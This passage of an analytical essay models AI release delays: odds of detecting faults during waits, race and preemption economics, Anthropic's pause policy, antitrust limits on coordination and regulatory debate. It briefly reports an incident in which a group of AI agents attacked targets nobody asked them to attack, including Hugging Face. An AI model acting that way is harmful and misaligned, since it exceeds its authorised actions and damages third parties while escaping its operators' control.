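The wait is more useful if problems tend to show up on their own and the developer will act on them. Anthropic's 14-day wait covers only capabilities research, so staff can use the model for other work in the meantime (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Suppose the developer is 80% sure that the model has no serious fault, and a faulty model shows its fault on average once every 30 days of use. The chance that a faulty model shows nothing for t days is then e^(−t/30).

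| Length of wait | Chance that a faulty model reveals its fault | Belief that the model is sound if nothing happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3% | 81% |
| 14 days | 37% | 86% |
| 60 days | 86% | 97% |
| 90 days | 95% | 99% |

With the running example's cutoff of 90%, 14 quiet days are too few and 60 are more than enough. The length of the wait therefore sets the standard of evidence, but only for faults that appear at a known rate. If a fault appeared only once a year, 90 quiet days would raise the belief only to 84%.

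Pausing for a fixed period has two advantages over pausing until a condition is met. The developer cannot end the pause early after a lucky result, the way the prosecutor stops as soon as the evidence reaches the judge's cutoff. An outsider can also check that the developer kept to the pause by using a calendar and a record of who used the model, without judging whether the evidence is good enough.

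It also slows progress, though by less than its own length, because research continues with the older model. Suppose the old model doubles the pace of research and the new one would triple it. In 14 days with the old model, researchers do work that would take 28 days without AI. The new model would get them through it in 9.3 days, so the wait sets them back by 4.7 days. In general,

time lost = length of wait × (1 − pace with old model ÷ pace with new model).

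The loss is greater when the new model is a bigger improvement, and it recurs with every model.

### How a rival reduces the value of waiting

Delay has a further cost if a competitor may release first. In the opening section's example, a developer whose model has passed four rounds has odds of 16 to 1 that the model is safe. Releasing it now is worth 0.41, and testing once more is worth 0.54, a gain of 0.13. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a rival releases during that extra round and takes the whole benefit, leaving the developer with nothing. Testing once more is then worth

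0.8 × 0.54 = 0.43,

and the gain falls to 0.02. If the rival's chance is h, the gain disappears when (1 − h) × 0.54 = 0.41, which is at about 24%.

The table also gives the approval standard for a developer that can run at most one more round and loses nothing else by waiting.

| Chance that a rival releases in the next round | Gain from another test at 16 to 1 | Approval standard |
|---|---|---|
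| 0% | 0.13 | 96.4% |
| 10% | 0.08 | 95.4% |
| 20% | 0.02 | 94.4% |
| 50% | −0.14 | 92.3% |
| 100% | −0.41 | 90% |

As with open weights, even a rival that is certain to release next round cannot push the standard below the 90% cutoff.

This changes if losing the race harms the developer beyond the missed opportunity. Suppose investors and staff would leave, and the developer values that outcome at −1. If it were otherwise certain to lose, it would release whenever 10p − 9 was greater than −1, which means at any belief above 80%. Fear of falling behind can therefore lead a developer to release a model that it expects to do more harm than good.

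### Racing to be first

The rival is making the same calculation, so its chance of releasing is not fixed. In 1985, Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole analyzed this kind of interaction between two companies deciding when to adopt a new technology whose cost is falling. Both would like to wait for a lower cost, but whoever adopts first earns more until the other follows. If one company plans to adopt at the best time for a leader, the other gains by adopting slightly earlier, and then the first gains by adopting earlier still. This process, called preemption, stops only when adopting first is worth no more than adopting second.

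In the running example, the second developer to release gets nothing. Two developers with the same evidence would therefore release as soon as their belief passed 90%. Release at that point is worth almost nothing on average, so competition would have eliminated the value of waiting.

Fudenberg and Tirole also found that both companies may wait if moving first gains them little. Suppose two developers at 16 to 1 would split the market equally if they both tested once more and then released. Each could expect half of 0.54, or 0.27. A developer that released immediately could expect its market share times 0.41, which is more than 0.27 only if that share is above 66%. If the rival can respond quickly enough to keep the share below that, neither developer gains by releasing immediately.

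Later work on real options found that competition can lead companies to wait either less or longer. Steven Grenadier showed in 2002 that the value of waiting shrinks quickly as the number of competitors grows. In the same year, Helen Weeds showed that two competing companies may put off research for longer than a single company would, because each fears starting a patent race.

How much a delay harms Anthropic depends on how close its rivals are and how much of its business they would take. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, since leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a rival takes three months on average to catch up, and is equally likely to do so at any time, the chance of it catching up within six weeks is 37%. That is above the 24% limit, but the limit assumes that the rival takes all of Anthropic's business, and many customers use models from several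 companies. Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), although a single day's price can reflect other news.

### Learning from a rival's release

A rival that goes first also provides evidence. Suppose its model is so similar that its release shows whether the developer's own model is safe, and that it takes only half of the benefit. The developer would then release its model only if it was safe, which is worth 0.5 × 16/17 = 0.47. With a 20% chance of this happening during the next round, testing once more is worth

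0.8 × 0.54 + 0.2 × 0.47 = 0.53.

The gain from the extra round is 0.12, almost as much as without a rival. It was 0.02 when the rival took everything and the developer learned nothing.

If the rival were certain to release, the developer would do better to release second as long as it kept at least 44% of the benefit. But if every developer reasons this way, nobody releases first. Christophe Chamley and Douglas Gale showed in 1994 that companies that learn from one another's investments may all hold back from worthwhile projects.

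Developers learn from each other's mistakes. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has begun to speed up its own development. The second is an incident at OpenAI in which a large group of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if this had happened to it. Such an incident is most informative about developers that train their models in similar ways, and much less informative about a competitor's safeguards against misuse, which may have quite different weaknesses.

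### The February argument against pausing alone

Nine months earlier, Anthropic had given up a promise to pause. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to stop developing and deploying models if it could not put adequate protections in place before the models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The new version of February 24, 2026 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic does not commit to following the industry recommendations if its competitors do not.

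Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

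A reader's comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on LessWrong, puts illustrative numbers on the argument. If things have an 80% chance of going well with Anthropic moving quickly and a 60% chance with anyone else in the lead, Anthropic should not simply stop. But a temporary pause could also make its own models safer. Suppose it raises the 80% to 90%, with a chance h of handing the lead to a rival. Pausing is better if

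0.9 × (1 − h) + 0.6 × h > 0.8,

which holds when h is below one in three. At the rate of catching up assumed earlier, a pause could last about five weeks before the risk became too great. The February argument is thus much stronger against a long pause than against a short one. It is also compatible with what Anthropic did in November, since the company had declined to promise a pause in advance, not ruled one out.

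The weak point is that each developer decides for itself who is careful. If OpenAI gave its own models 80% and Anthropic's 60%, it would have the same reason to keep going, and neither would stop. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that a company racing to lead draws its rivals into the race. Anthropic replies that a leading company's good practices spread because job candidates and customers ask other companies for them. Its rivals have expressed support, but their statements don't commit anyone to a delay. In September the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. OpenAI's leaders also called for shared limits on the day of Amodei's second essay.

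Outsiders may not be able to tell whether a delay is real. Another LessWrong reader asked whether Anthropic had just finished training some models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. The company's embedded evaluators, who Johnson says include METR, SecureBio and Accenture, are outside testers with roughly the access of employees, and they could help settle such doubts.

### Why developers cannot simply agree to wait

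In the example with two developers, each would get 0.27 by waiting together and almost nothing by racing. An agreement to wait would benefit both, and the public too if the extra test keeps an unsafe model off the market. However, US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to hold back products could well be one. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution controls. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to let a society of engineers defend its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that the ban protected public safety.

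Such agreements are legally suspect for good reason. In the running example, one more round of testing after five straight passes adds nothing. Two developers might still want to delay, because each could keep selling its current model without the expense of launching a new one. They could say the delay was for safety, and customers would have trouble proving otherwise.

In his September essay, Amodei called some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and said they would need government support. He also wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing their commercial advantage. An antitrust lawyer would worry about coordination that protects that advantage. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and proposes a way to structure safety talks in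 the meantime.

A delay required by law avoids most of this problem, because companies can obey the law without making an agreement with each other. American courts also allow competitors to lobby together for legislation. A required delay removes much of the fear that a rival will release first, at least among the companies it covers. It would not cover Chinese developers, and Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of them.

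### Too much regulation, or too little delay

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's legislative plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they regulate. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that risk assessments and audits are fixed costs. A large developer can spread them over a single family of models, but a business that makes many small custom models cannot. If an assessment costs $5 million, that is 0.05% of the revenue from a model that earns $10 billion and all the revenue from one that earns $5 million.

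This is a strong objection to rules that cover every model, but a weaker one to the waiting period, which would apply only to frontier models with significantly greater capabilities. The wait would hold back the leaders most and give smaller companies time to catch up. Safety advocates also reply that small models can be dangerous, especially those that users can download and modify.

In September, Sacks had told the labs to slow down without asking for anything in return. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wanted product liability to discipline them. Amodei wants to keep liability but doesn't think it is enough. The theory of preemption supports him on this point, because a company that fears losing its position to a rival may release too early even if it expects to pay for some of the harm.

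The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has the opposite complaint. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates how long each measure would delay dangerous or highly capable AI.

| Measure | Median delay, according to the group's model |
|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait, applied to each new model | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work |
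| 60-to-90-day wait, applied to each improvement from January 2027 | About 2 months for AI research, 3.5 to 5 months for white-collar work |

The training delay has so little effect because Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks. The 14-day wait has a larger effect because it recurs. These figures are all uncertain, and Lifland thinks the first is slightly too low. They also measure only time, whereas Anthropic's main aim was to have better security and alignment before training began. If it achieves that, the delay could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same date.

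The AI Futures Project, though, thinks time matters most. It believes making superintelligent AI safe will take many years, longer than the US lead over China, so it wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international deal. It also disagrees with Amodei about how a law should slow development. Amodei prefers to block the training or deployment of models that pass a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety, because that would give companies a reason to improve safety. The AI Futures Project prefers a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Amodei's rule needs someone who can judge whether a model is safe enough, which current tests often cannot show. Officials could enforce a cap by measuring computer use, but the cap would slow safe and unsafe work alike.
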